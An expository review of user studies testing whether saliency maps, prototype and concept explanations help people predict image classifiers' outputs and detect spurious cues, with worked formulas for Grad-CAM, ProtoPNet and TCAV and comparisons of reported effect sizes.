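# Do saliency maps, prototypes and concept explanations help people understand image classifiers? The evidence from user studies

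## What are these explanations, and how can one test whether they help?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "wolf", "pneumonia" or "red-bellied woodpecker". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until its labels agree with those on a large collection of labelled photographs, so nobody writes rules for telling the classes apart. The network can be very accurate and still rely on something nobody intended, such as the snow behind most of the wolves in the collection. A feature like this, which goes with the class in the training data but does not define it, is called a spurious cue.

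Many published methods attach an explanation to a classifier's output. For images, the main forms are coloured maps of the regions that mattered, comparisons with training images, and accounts in terms of visual properties such as stripes. Researchers hope that a doctor, engineer or auditor who sees the explanation will understand the classifier better, notice its faults, or know when to overrule it. Testing whether this happens requires experiments with people, and the results depend heavily on the participants' task and the comparison group.

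### What a classifier computes

The running example is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker with a red cap and black-and-white bars across its back. The photograph comes from CUB, a standard research collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

A network trained on CUB computes one number for each species, the logit. A higher logit means more support for that species. A function called softmax then turns the logits $y^1, \dots, y^{200}$ into probabilities that add up to one:

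$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

If there were only three species, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The network's label is the species with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A confidence of 87% does not guarantee that the network is right 87 times in 100.

An image classifier computes many layers of intermediate results between the pixels and the logits. Most explanation methods for images were developed around convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a set of small filters across the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values (activations) wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters typically respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger things such as a beak. The later maps are also coarse. In the bird network from *This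 Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), a photograph 224 pixels on a side is reduced to 128, 256 or 512 feature maps, each only 7 cells by 7. The values at one cell position across all the maps form a list of numbers that describes one patch of the photograph.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an overlay on an image that marks the regions credited with a classifier's output. The algorithm that produces it is called an attribution method. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used attribution methods. It works in two steps on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.

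The first step gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight for the class $c$ under study, here the red-bellied woodpecker. The weight is the average, over all $Z$ cells of the grid, of how much the logit $y^c$ would change if the value in that cell rose slightly:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The second step adds up the feature maps in proportion to their weights and sets every negative total to zero, an operation called ReLU:

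$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose the network had two feature maps, one for red caps with a weight of 0.5 and one for leaves with a weight of −0.2. A cell over the bird's head, with values of 4 and 1, would score 1.8. A leafy cell, with values of 0 and 3, would score −0.6, which becomes zero. Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph and colours it, so the viewer sees a warm patch over the head.

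Grad-CAM's formula starts from one class's logit, so a different class should give a different map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained a map over the cat for "tiger cat" and one over the dog for "boxer". However, *CASE* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM often gives nearly identical maps for a network's two highest-scoring labels.

Other gradient methods, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, compute the logit's sensitivity to each pixel and average it over several altered versions of the picture. Perturbation methods change the picture, for example by covering one patch after another, and measure how far the score for the class falls.

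All of these mark a place in the image. A warm patch on the woodpecker's head doesn't show whether the classifier used the colour of the cap, the beak or the eye. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard network labelled "shovel". A heatmap highlights part of the picture but doesn't explain why that part should suggest a shovel.

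### Prototypes and nearest neighbours

A prototype explanation compares parts of the image with stored parts of training images. The best-known system is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues trained to identify 200 bird species. It stores ten prototypes for each species. Each prototype is a list of numbers, which training sets equal to the list the network computes for an actual patch of a training photograph of that species, so that software can display the patch.

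Given a new photograph, the network compares each prototype $\mathbf{p}_j$ with the description $\mathbf{z}$ of every patch and keeps the best match:

$$s_j = \max_{\mathbf{z}} \log \frac{\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The similarity score is high when some patch lies close to the prototype and shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. The logit of each species is then a weighted sum of the scores, $y^c = \sum_j w_{cj} s_j$. Each prototype starts training with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, and training later pushes the negative weights towards zero. For the woodpecker photograph, the bird's head matched a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing with a score of 4.392. At a weight of 1, these two matches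 would add 10.891 to the woodpecker's logit. The viewer sees the matched patches side by side with their scores.

Grad-CAM analyses a network after it has been trained. The main argument for ProtoPNet is that it compares image patches with prototypes as part of the classification itself. On cropped bird photographs, versions of ProtoPNet scored between 3.5 percentage points below and 2.9 points above ordinary networks of the same design, so any loss of accuracy was modest. However, two patches that the network represents with similar numbers may not look alike to a person.

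A nearest-neighbour explanation is simpler and needs no change to the network. It consists of the training images of the predicted class that lie closest to the input in the network's internal representation, so the viewer of the woodpecker would see a few other woodpeckers.

### Concept explanations

A concept explanation accounts for the output in terms of recurring visual properties that the network represents. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which the user picks the property. To find out whether stripes matter to the label "red-bellied woodpecker", the user collects pictures of striped things (some of the original experiments used 30 per concept) and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the network's activations for the two sets at a chosen layer. The concept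 activation vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

The next step is to ask how much the woodpecker logit would change if the activations moved a little in that direction. Writing $f(x)$ for the activations that photograph $x$ produces, $h_c$ for the rest of the network up to the logit, and $v$ for the vector, the answer is the directional derivative

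$$S(x) = \nabla h_c(f(x)) \cdot v$$

A concept's score for the class is the share of woodpecker photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If moving towards "striped" raised the logit in 51 of 60 photographs, the score would be 0.85. Any random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The score ignores how large each influence is, so a concept with a tiny positive influence on every photograph would get the maximum score of 1.0.

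With this method, users find only the concepts they thought to look for. Fel and colleagues automate the search. They cut many crops out of the images that the network assigns to a class, record the network's activations for each crop, and stack them in a table $A$ with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates $A$ by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, $A \approx UW^{\mathsf T}$. Each column of $W$ is a candidate concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Because nothing can cancel out, each crop becomes a sum of parts. People work out what a concept is by looking at the crops with the highest values for it. For the class "chain saw", the researchers recognised the engine and the blade, but also human heads, jeans and tree trunks. The "shovel" prediction for the astronaut rested mainly on one concept that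 resembled dirt and another that resembled ski pants.

A concept bottleneck model is designed to predict concepts first and then compute its label from them alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one to identify bird species from 112 predicted attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. If the network misses a bird's barred back, a user can correct that attribute and see how the label changes. The most accurate version misclassified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for a standard network. Corrections raised accuracy substantially, but Koh and colleagues simulated them with the dataset's own attribute labels, without human participants. The more recent *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates its corrections in the same way. A network can also learn to use information other than the concepts, so *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*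 (2025) checks whether changing the concept values changes the prediction.

### The kinds of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to real work. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do all or part of their real job with the explanation, as when radiologists diagnose from X-rays. In a human-grounded evaluation, people who usually have no special training do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. A functionally grounded evaluation uses a formula instead of people. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with maps made by covering patches of the image and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This measures faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what drives the output. Doshi-Velez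 and Kim consider such formulas most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them.

In studies with people, the most direct test of understanding is to have them predict the model's output. In forward simulation, a participant sees an image of a woodpecker and says what label the network will give it. The correct answer is the label the network actually gives, even if that label is wrong. Counterfactual simulation tests whether participants understand how changing the input affects the output, such as whether the label would stay the same if the bird's cap were brown. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) changed the input and asked participants to predict the new output. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants change the input themselves and try to get a different prediction. A model's simulatability for a person is how well that person can do these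 tasks.

In a second kind of task, participants look for the model's faults. Experimenters may train a classifier on photos of wolves in snow and test whether participants notice that it relies on the snow, or ask them whether a particular prediction is wrong.

In a decision-support task, the participant judges the image or the prediction with the model's help. Researchers measure human-AI team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. The typical failure is over-reliance, or accepting a wrong prediction. The task can be multiple choice, as in *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which showed participants four predictions with their explanations and asked which was correct.

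Finally, experimenters can ask people to rate explanations. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowd workers explanations from two networks that had given the same correct label and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. With a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, the average was 1.27 in favour of the more accurate network, compared with 1.00 for an older kind of map. The predictions were identical, so the maps must have carried some information about quality. These ratings don't show whether the workers could have predicted either network's output or caught its mistakes. Hase and Bansal collected both ratings and predictions, using text and tabular data rather than images, and found that highly rated explanations were not the ones that helped people predict the model's output.

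These tasks have different targets, and success at one need not carry over to another. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 studies with human participants and sorted their measures under three targets: the true label, the model's prediction, and the model's error. Someone who knows nothing about birds might learn that the network answers "red-bellied woodpecker" whenever it is given a picture of a red-capped bird. That person could predict the network's answers very well and have no idea which were wrong. In one common set-up, there are only two classes and participants see the model's prediction, so judging whether the model has erred amounts to judging the true label.

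### What to compare with

Comparing people's scores with chance is the weakest test of whether an explanation helps, because people can learn to predict a classifier's output from examples alone. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), participants studied leaf images with a classifier's predictions, then predicted which of two classes it would assign to new images. Guessing would have scored 50%, but participants who never saw an explanation scored 70.1% in the first session and 78.6% in the third. If participants who saw an explanation had scored 70%, they would have beaten chance even though the explanation hadn't helped them.

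A somewhat better comparison is a map unrelated to the model. Colin and colleagues gave one group maps of whatever stands out to the eye in an image, regardless of the classifier. This controls for the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people look harder, but an irrelevant map may also mislead them. On a set of everyday photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified, the score of the group with irrelevant maps had fallen to 48.5% by the third session, while the group with no maps stood at 58.8%. With about 30 people in each group, the gap may be partly noise, but it shows how a method could outperform irrelevant maps without helping people.

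A no-explanation baseline, in which people see the same images and predictions without the explanation, shows how much the explanation adds. Colin and colleagues use this baseline in their Utility score, which divides people's accuracy with explanations by their accuracy without them.

Stronger tests compare an explanation with other information that is easy to produce, such as the confidence score, which every classifier computes anyway. If a percentage next to the label helps people catch errors as well as a heatmap does, there is little reason to add the heatmap. Plain example images can also serve as a comparison. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021), for example, compared saliency maps with nearest neighbours. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest adding explanations written by people, at least for tests on real tasks.

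An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A network sorts 100 photographs into woodpeckers and sparrows and gets 80 right. One group of participants must predict its answers without explanations. They can tell the two birds apart, so they always name the true species and match the network on 80 photographs without understanding anything about it. A second group has studied saliency maps and tries to anticipate mistakes. They foresee 8 of the 20 errors but also expect errors on 14 photographs that the network gets right, so they match it on 66 + 8 = 74. Both groups then continue in the same way with a new set in which the network is right on exactly half of the photographs.

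| Condition | Network right on 80 of 100 | Network right on 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% | 50% |
| No explanation | 80% | 50% |
| Saliency maps | 74% | 61% |

On the first set, people shown the maps score 24 points above chance but 6 points below people shown no explanation. On the second set, people shown the maps score higher than those shown no explanation, because naming the true species no longer helps and the small amount that the second group learned about the network's errors now affects the scores. For this reason, Hase and Bansal balance their test items in this way. They also require an answer on every item, since a method could otherwise look good by covering only a few easy cases.

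### Label leakage

In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, participants see the explanation next to the test image while they predict the network's output. Many explanations make this task trivial. A participant who has to guess the network's label for a woodpecker can read off the answer if the image appears beside ten matched patches from photographs of red-bellied woodpeckers. This problem is called label leakage, and it means that a high score is not evidence of understanding. Saliency maps can leak the label too. Selvaraju and colleagues showed crowd workers visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each visualisation depicted. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with the sharpened Grad-CAM and 44.44% with an older method. This is a reasonable test of whether the maps are specific to a class, but class-specific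 maps would also let participants predict the network's label without learning anything about how it behaves.

A good explanation can still leak the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time on one set of language questions and about 97% on another. They tried to correct for this by using a program to check whether the output can be recovered from the explanation alone, which splits the test items into leaking and non-leaking ones. Within each group, they compute how much the explanation improves predictions over seeing only the input, and they average the two gains with equal weight. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) doubts that averaging solves the problem and withholds explanations at test time. Hase and Bansal did the same in their forward test, as did Colin and colleagues.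 Participants study explained examples and then predict the output for new ones that carry no explanation. This makes the test harder, because an explanation that makes sense of one image scores nothing unless it also teaches people a general rule.

Hiding class names is a less secure defence. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, worked with texts and used language models in place of human participants. They replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0" and tried an empty explanation that only stated which class was meant. It outscored every real concept method they tested. They recommend adding such an explanation as a comparison whenever class names are hidden.

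In decision-support tasks, people can usually see the prediction already, so an explanation cannot leak the label, but it can still make that label look more likely than it is. Many attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, compute their map for one chosen class, and Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that such methods can exaggerate the likelihood of that class by leaving out features that count against it. In their example, a hospital note containing the words "denies chest pain" might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but a reader who sees the highlighted words without "denies" might estimate 80%. Grad-CAM's last step removes contrary evidence in the same way, by setting negative values to zero.

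## Do saliency maps help people predict what a classifier will do?

Several experiments compare how well people predict a network's answers with and without saliency maps. In most of them, the maps helped little or not at all, and in one pair of experiments they made people's predictions worse. The maps helped a great deal when the network followed one simple rule that a map could reveal.

### Cats and horses

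In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict the output of a network that detects 20 kinds of object in photographs. For seven test images, participants predicted whether the network would report a cat, and for another seven, whether it would report a horse. With each test image, they saw 12 similar training images and the network's result for each. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported one that wasn't there in three.

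Half of the participants also saw a saliency map beside each of the 12 examples. The test image never had a map, so that a map could not reveal the answer. Half of the people with maps, and half of those without, saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest scores for each example. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This attribution method passes the score for a class back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed, until every pixel has a share. Red pixels support the class and blue ones count against it.

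People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. On 14 images, that is less than one extra correct prediction per person. If the maps had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 4.5% of the time, just under the conventional 5% threshold. The bar charts made no significant difference, and participants were equally confident in all four groups.

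Even 60.7% is a poor score on this test. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 test images, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants did worse because they mostly expected the network to be right. They expected a correct output 67.3% of the time, but the network was correct only 42.9% of the time. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. These differences are large, although Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these types of outcome.

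The maps had a much stronger effect on what people thought the network was using. Before each prediction, participants listed two or three features they believed the network was sensitive to. For participants with maps, 83.9% of these features were things a map can mark, such as the animal's legs or outline, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often named general properties such as colour or the background.

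A viewer who knows that the network responds to a horse's legs still can't be sure it will recognize the horse in a new photograph, where the legs may be half hidden or seen from another angle. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map doesn't show how far the score would fall without the legs. It also can't mark low contrast or poor lighting, which affect the whole image. The maps were least informative when the network missed an animal. They mark evidence for a class, so they are nearly empty when the network detected little evidence, and a viewer can't tell from an empty map what was lacking.

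### Guessing the wrong label

A study can stop people from assuming that the classifier is right by telling them it made a mistake. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed crowd workers images that a classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct label, and asked which wrong label it had given. The workers chose between the classifier's actual answer and four labels drawn at random from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Some workers also saw five saliency maps of the image: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from a perturbation method that blacks out all but the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the picture.

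The first experiment used 100 images with maps and a different 100 without. Workers picked the right option 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. This comparison was loose because the images differed and most workers took part in both conditions. The second experiment used the same 200 new images in both conditions, and no worker took part in both. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. In total, 150 workers gave 3,800 answers.

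These maps were generated for the test images and explained the same prediction that workers had to guess. Label leakage should therefore have raised the scores of workers who saw them, which makes the drop more surprising.

Shen and Huang sorted the errors by their apparent cause. In the second experiment, 112 of the 200 errors involved an object that looks like something else. Workers correctly guessed the network's wrong label for 84% of these without maps and 66% with them, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The random answer options probably contributed, because when a network mistakes an object for a similar one, the wrong label is usually the only one of the five options that resembles anything in the picture. A person can then find it just by looking, and five unfamiliar overlays, three of them mostly black, may only be a distraction.

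Maps also lowered accuracy, from 59% to 41%, when the network had apparently relied on the scene, as when it labelled an image "shower curtain" because it showed a bathroom, though there was no curtain in it. There were only 18 of these images, however. Accuracy was 5 points higher with maps when the network had relied on one part of an object, and 3 points higher when it had labelled a different object in the picture, but these differences may be due to chance.

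Workers in the experiments saw all five maps on one page, so a single well-chosen map might have done less harm. If the answer options had been more alike, such as five breeds of dog, people without maps would have found the task much harder, and the maps could have helped more.

### People expect the classifier to agree with them

A larger experiment, in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), directly tested whether people assume that a network classifies images as they do. The 631 participants predicted which of two labels ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had given to each of about 150 ImageNet photographs. The network had misclassified two thirds of them. A participant who recognised everything and assumed that the network had labelled it all correctly would therefore score 33%.

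The 76 participants who saw only the photographs came fairly close to this pattern, predicting 85.3% of the network's correct answers and 32.5% of its errors. Another 66 participants, who also saw saliency maps and four training images that an algorithm had selected as helpful, predicted 78.9% of the correct answers and 44.0% of the errors. Overall, this second group predicted 55.0% of the network's answers, compared with 49.8% for the first group.

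That gain depends on the unusual mix of images. The explanations raised people's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on images the network got wrong and lowered it by 6.4 points on images it got right. If both effects stayed the same, explanations would lower people's overall accuracy for any network that is right more than about 64% of the time. With a network that is right on 80% of images, people would correctly predict 74.7% of its answers without explanations and 71.9% with them.

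Yang and colleagues could separate the effect of the maps from that of the training images, because some of their 15 groups saw only one or the other. Across all participants, maps improved people's predictions when the network was wrong and worsened them when it was right. Training images made no significant difference overall, although carefully selected ones led to better predictions than random ones when the network was right. The maps helped most with errors on familiar categories, where people had been most confident that the network would agree with them.

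Participants may have predicted the network's errors better partly because they had become more suspicious of it. With only two options, anyone who stops expecting the true label picks the wrong one. But if participants had switched some of their answers at random, a gain of 11.4 points on the errors would have lowered their score on the correct answers by about 14.5 points, more than twice the actual loss. The explanations must have given them some information about which images the network gets wrong.

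As in Shen and Huang's experiments, people saw a map of the image they were judging. In one example, the network labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole", and the map gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building. A viewer could work out the label from that map without learning anything about how the network treats other barns. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people infer the label by comparing the map with the one they would have drawn to justify each label. In a preregistered study, the theory closely matched participants' predictions.

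Suspicion of the network may also help explain why the two sets of results differ. Shen and Huang's workers already knew that the network was wrong, so doubting it could not help them identify which mistake it had made.

### Six methods on three tasks

Colin and colleagues, whose design the previous section introduced, tested whether people can learn a rule from maps and apply it to new images. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers for three tasks, and 723 passed the screening. To pass, workers had to complete a practice task, answer questions about the instructions, and recognise images still available on their screen. Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw maps from one attribution method each, one saw no maps, and one saw maps unrelated to the network.

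In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's label and, in the groups with maps, the map. They then predicted the network's label for seven new images without maps. They could look back at the five examples while answering, so the test did not depend on memory. Nobody saw the true labels.

Written out for $K$ training images, the Utility score is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied } K \text{ images with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied } K \text{ images without maps}}$$

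A ratio of 1 means the maps made no difference. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios across the sessions, which in practice is close to their average.

In the first task, the network had to tell huskies from wolves. Colin and colleagues had trained it on a biased collection, so it went by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Half of the images that participants saw were misclassified. The group without maps predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the network's answers in the three sessions. The Grad-CAM group reached 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%. The ratios are

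$$\frac{77.6}{55.7} = 1.39, \qquad \frac{85.7}{66.2} = 1.29, \qquad \frac{84.1}{62.9} = 1.34,$$

and their average is 1.34. In absolute terms, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted about 17 of the 21 test images correctly, and people without maps about 13. SmoothGrad and a perturbation method called Occlusion also helped significantly.

The second task used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by overall shape. The network relied on fine details such as the veins and the edge of the leaf. Even people without maps did quite well, but people using three of the map methods scored significantly higher. The best method was the plain gradient, which colours each pixel by how strongly the network's score depends on it. Its group scored 83.2%, 88.7% and 82.4% in the three sessions. This was 13 points above the group without maps in the first session and 4 points above it in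 the third, so people seem to have learned sooner with these maps what many would have worked out from the examples.

For the third task, Colin and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and two species it often confuses, the red fox and the kit fox. They again showed equal numbers of its correct and incorrect answers. No method helped. The group without maps scored between 58.8% and 62.2%, and no group scored above 62.6% in any session.

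| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

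The table gives the overall Utility scores, with an asterisk where a method did significantly better than no maps. Groups of 30 are too small to rule out a slight benefit in the fox task, but none of the six scores for that task is above 1.

Scores in different columns are hard to compare, because the ratio's maximum depends on how well people do without help. Participants without maps averaged 61.6% on the huskies and wolves, so a group that got every answer right would have had a Utility of about 1.62. On the leaves they averaged 75.2%, so the maximum was only 1.33.

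The best method also changed with the task. Grad-CAM came first on the huskies and wolves, was unremarkable on the leaves and came last on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that the size of the decisive feature matters. Grad-CAM's coarse patches mark a large feature such as a snowy background well, while a plain gradient map breaks it into scattered dots. Those dots work better for thin features such as leaf veins. An engineer who doesn't yet know what the network relies on can't use this to choose a method. Common faithfulness scores did not identify the useful methods either.

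The foxes may be difficult for a different reason. A map shows where the evidence for the network's classification is, but not what that evidence is. Consistent with this, Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Saliency maps are better suited to counterfactual simulation, because a map that marks the regions that matter should help people predict what the classifier will do when someone covers them. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that a single map is a poor guide even to this, because a network can often recognise an object from several separate parts of the picture.

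To show this, they divided each image into a grid of 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that let the network keep at least 90% of its original confidence when it saw nothing else. A set counted only if removing any one patch lowered confidence below that level. For 80% of ImageNet images, ten patches or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the picture. An image had on average about two such sets with no patch in common, and between four and five if two sets could share one patch.

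A structured attention graph displays several of these sets. The top row has up to three masked versions of the image, each showing one sufficient set with the network's confidence. Below each version are others with one more patch removed, and so on, until the confidence drops below 40%. Suppose a network classifies an image as a goldfinch with 95% confidence when given only the head and a wing, and with 50% confidence when given only the wing. The graph shows both pictures with their percentages, so the viewer can see how much confidence drops when the head is removed.

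Shitole and colleagues divided 60 students into three groups, which used the graphs, Grad-CAM, or I-GOS, another attribution method. For each of ten questions, students saw two versions of an image with different parts covered and predicted which one the network would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered first without an explanation, scoring close to chance, and then again with one. With explanations, they averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10 using the graphs, 5.4 using I-GOS, and 5.3 using Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. Only the students with graphs were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

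The graphs took longer to read. They also gave students something close to the answer, because they showed the network's confidence for several masked versions of the same image, which the two ordinary maps did not. The experiment shows that people can use this information to answer questions about one picture, but it did not test whether the graphs would help them with the next picture. The layout also mattered. In a test with 40 more students, Shitole and colleagues removed either the links between the pictures or a feature that highlighted the relevant parts of the graph when a student clicked on an answer. Scores fell significantly in both cases, though students using graphs without the highlighting feature still scored higher than those using either kind of map.

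There is some evidence that ordinary maps also do little to help people who know machine learning. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked 43 such people to predict whether blurring a large rectangle of an image would change the answer of a network that detects trains and buses. People without maps were right 56.9% of the time. Those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM scored between 58.3% and 65.3%, depending on the method and on whether they had maps during the test or only beforehand. None of the differences was significant. Im and colleagues also drew artificial maps by simple rules, so that the highlighting would hint strongly at the answer. These did not improve scores significantly either, and people using them were right at most 68.1% of the time.

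With only about six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 10 points. Participants' descriptions of the network are more informative. If the network detected no train or bus in the original image, blurring the image did not change its output. Of the participants without maps, 83.3% described this simple pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Some people in the Grad-CAM group instead proposed elaborate theories, for example about the angle of the vehicle. People who had maps throughout mostly described reading each map in turn, and Im and colleagues suggest that this kept them from noticing patterns across images.

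In a second task in the same study, participants had to say which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. Their accuracy was 67.8% without maps, 80.0% with SmoothGrad maps during training only, and 48.9% when the maps also accompanied the test images. Neither difference met the study's strict threshold for significance, but the contrast is another reason to consider studies that withhold maps at test separately.

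Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, tested both kinds of simulation with 68 participants and a program that finds vehicles in driving scenes. The program's task was object detection, which requires locating every vehicle, rather than classifying a whole image. Everyone made predictions before and after a training phase in which they saw the program's hits, misses and false alarms, and half of them also saw saliency maps. Training made both groups better at predicting false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output, but not at predicting which vehicles the program would miss. The maps did not measurably increase either improvement. Eye-tracking suggested that this was because people already looked at the parts of the scene that affected the program's output.

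### Newer networks

Except in Shen and Huang's study, the classifiers in these experiments belong to VGG, Inception and ResNet, three families of convolutional networks from 2014 and 2015. Many current systems instead use vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Their saliency maps may look different, and they may make different mistakes.

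Recent work has not filled this gap. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including vision transformers, but only with automatic scores. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named objects from heatmaps and masked images, then chose the maps they found clearest. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. Neither group had to predict what a network would do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a forward-simulation experiment with heatmaps that overlapped the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, but its participants looked at plots of time series and predicted the answers of a simulated AI.

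Among studies of vision transformers, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) comes closest to this question. They analysed answers from 377 people about features inside six such networks, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Participants saw images that strongly activate a feature, then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. These tasks test whether people understand a component of the network, and someone could do them well without being able to predict the final label.

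No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have tested whether saliency maps help people predict the labels a vision transformer will assign. Researchers would need to choose the images for such a test carefully, because a very accurate network makes few errors that a map could help people predict.

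## Do saliency maps reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong cue?

Saliency maps highlight areas of an image, so they should be most useful when a classifier relies on something in the wrong area, such as the snow around a wolf or a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. A viewer who sees that area highlighted can tell that something is wrong without knowing what the network computes from it. The best-known experiment in favour of saliency maps used a task of this kind and found a large effect. Later experiments found weaker effects, especially when the network responded to both the object and the cue, or when people did not know which cue to look for.

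### Huskies and wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, an attribution method that works with any classifier. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, hides random sets of them, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the output based on which patches are visible. The patches with the highest weights form the explanation.

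Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether such explanations would expose it. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions.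 Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue, and the majority judgment was used.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named snow as the cue only after they had seen the explanations. The 12 who named it beforehand had also speculated about other patterns, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that students were much more certain about the snow afterwards.

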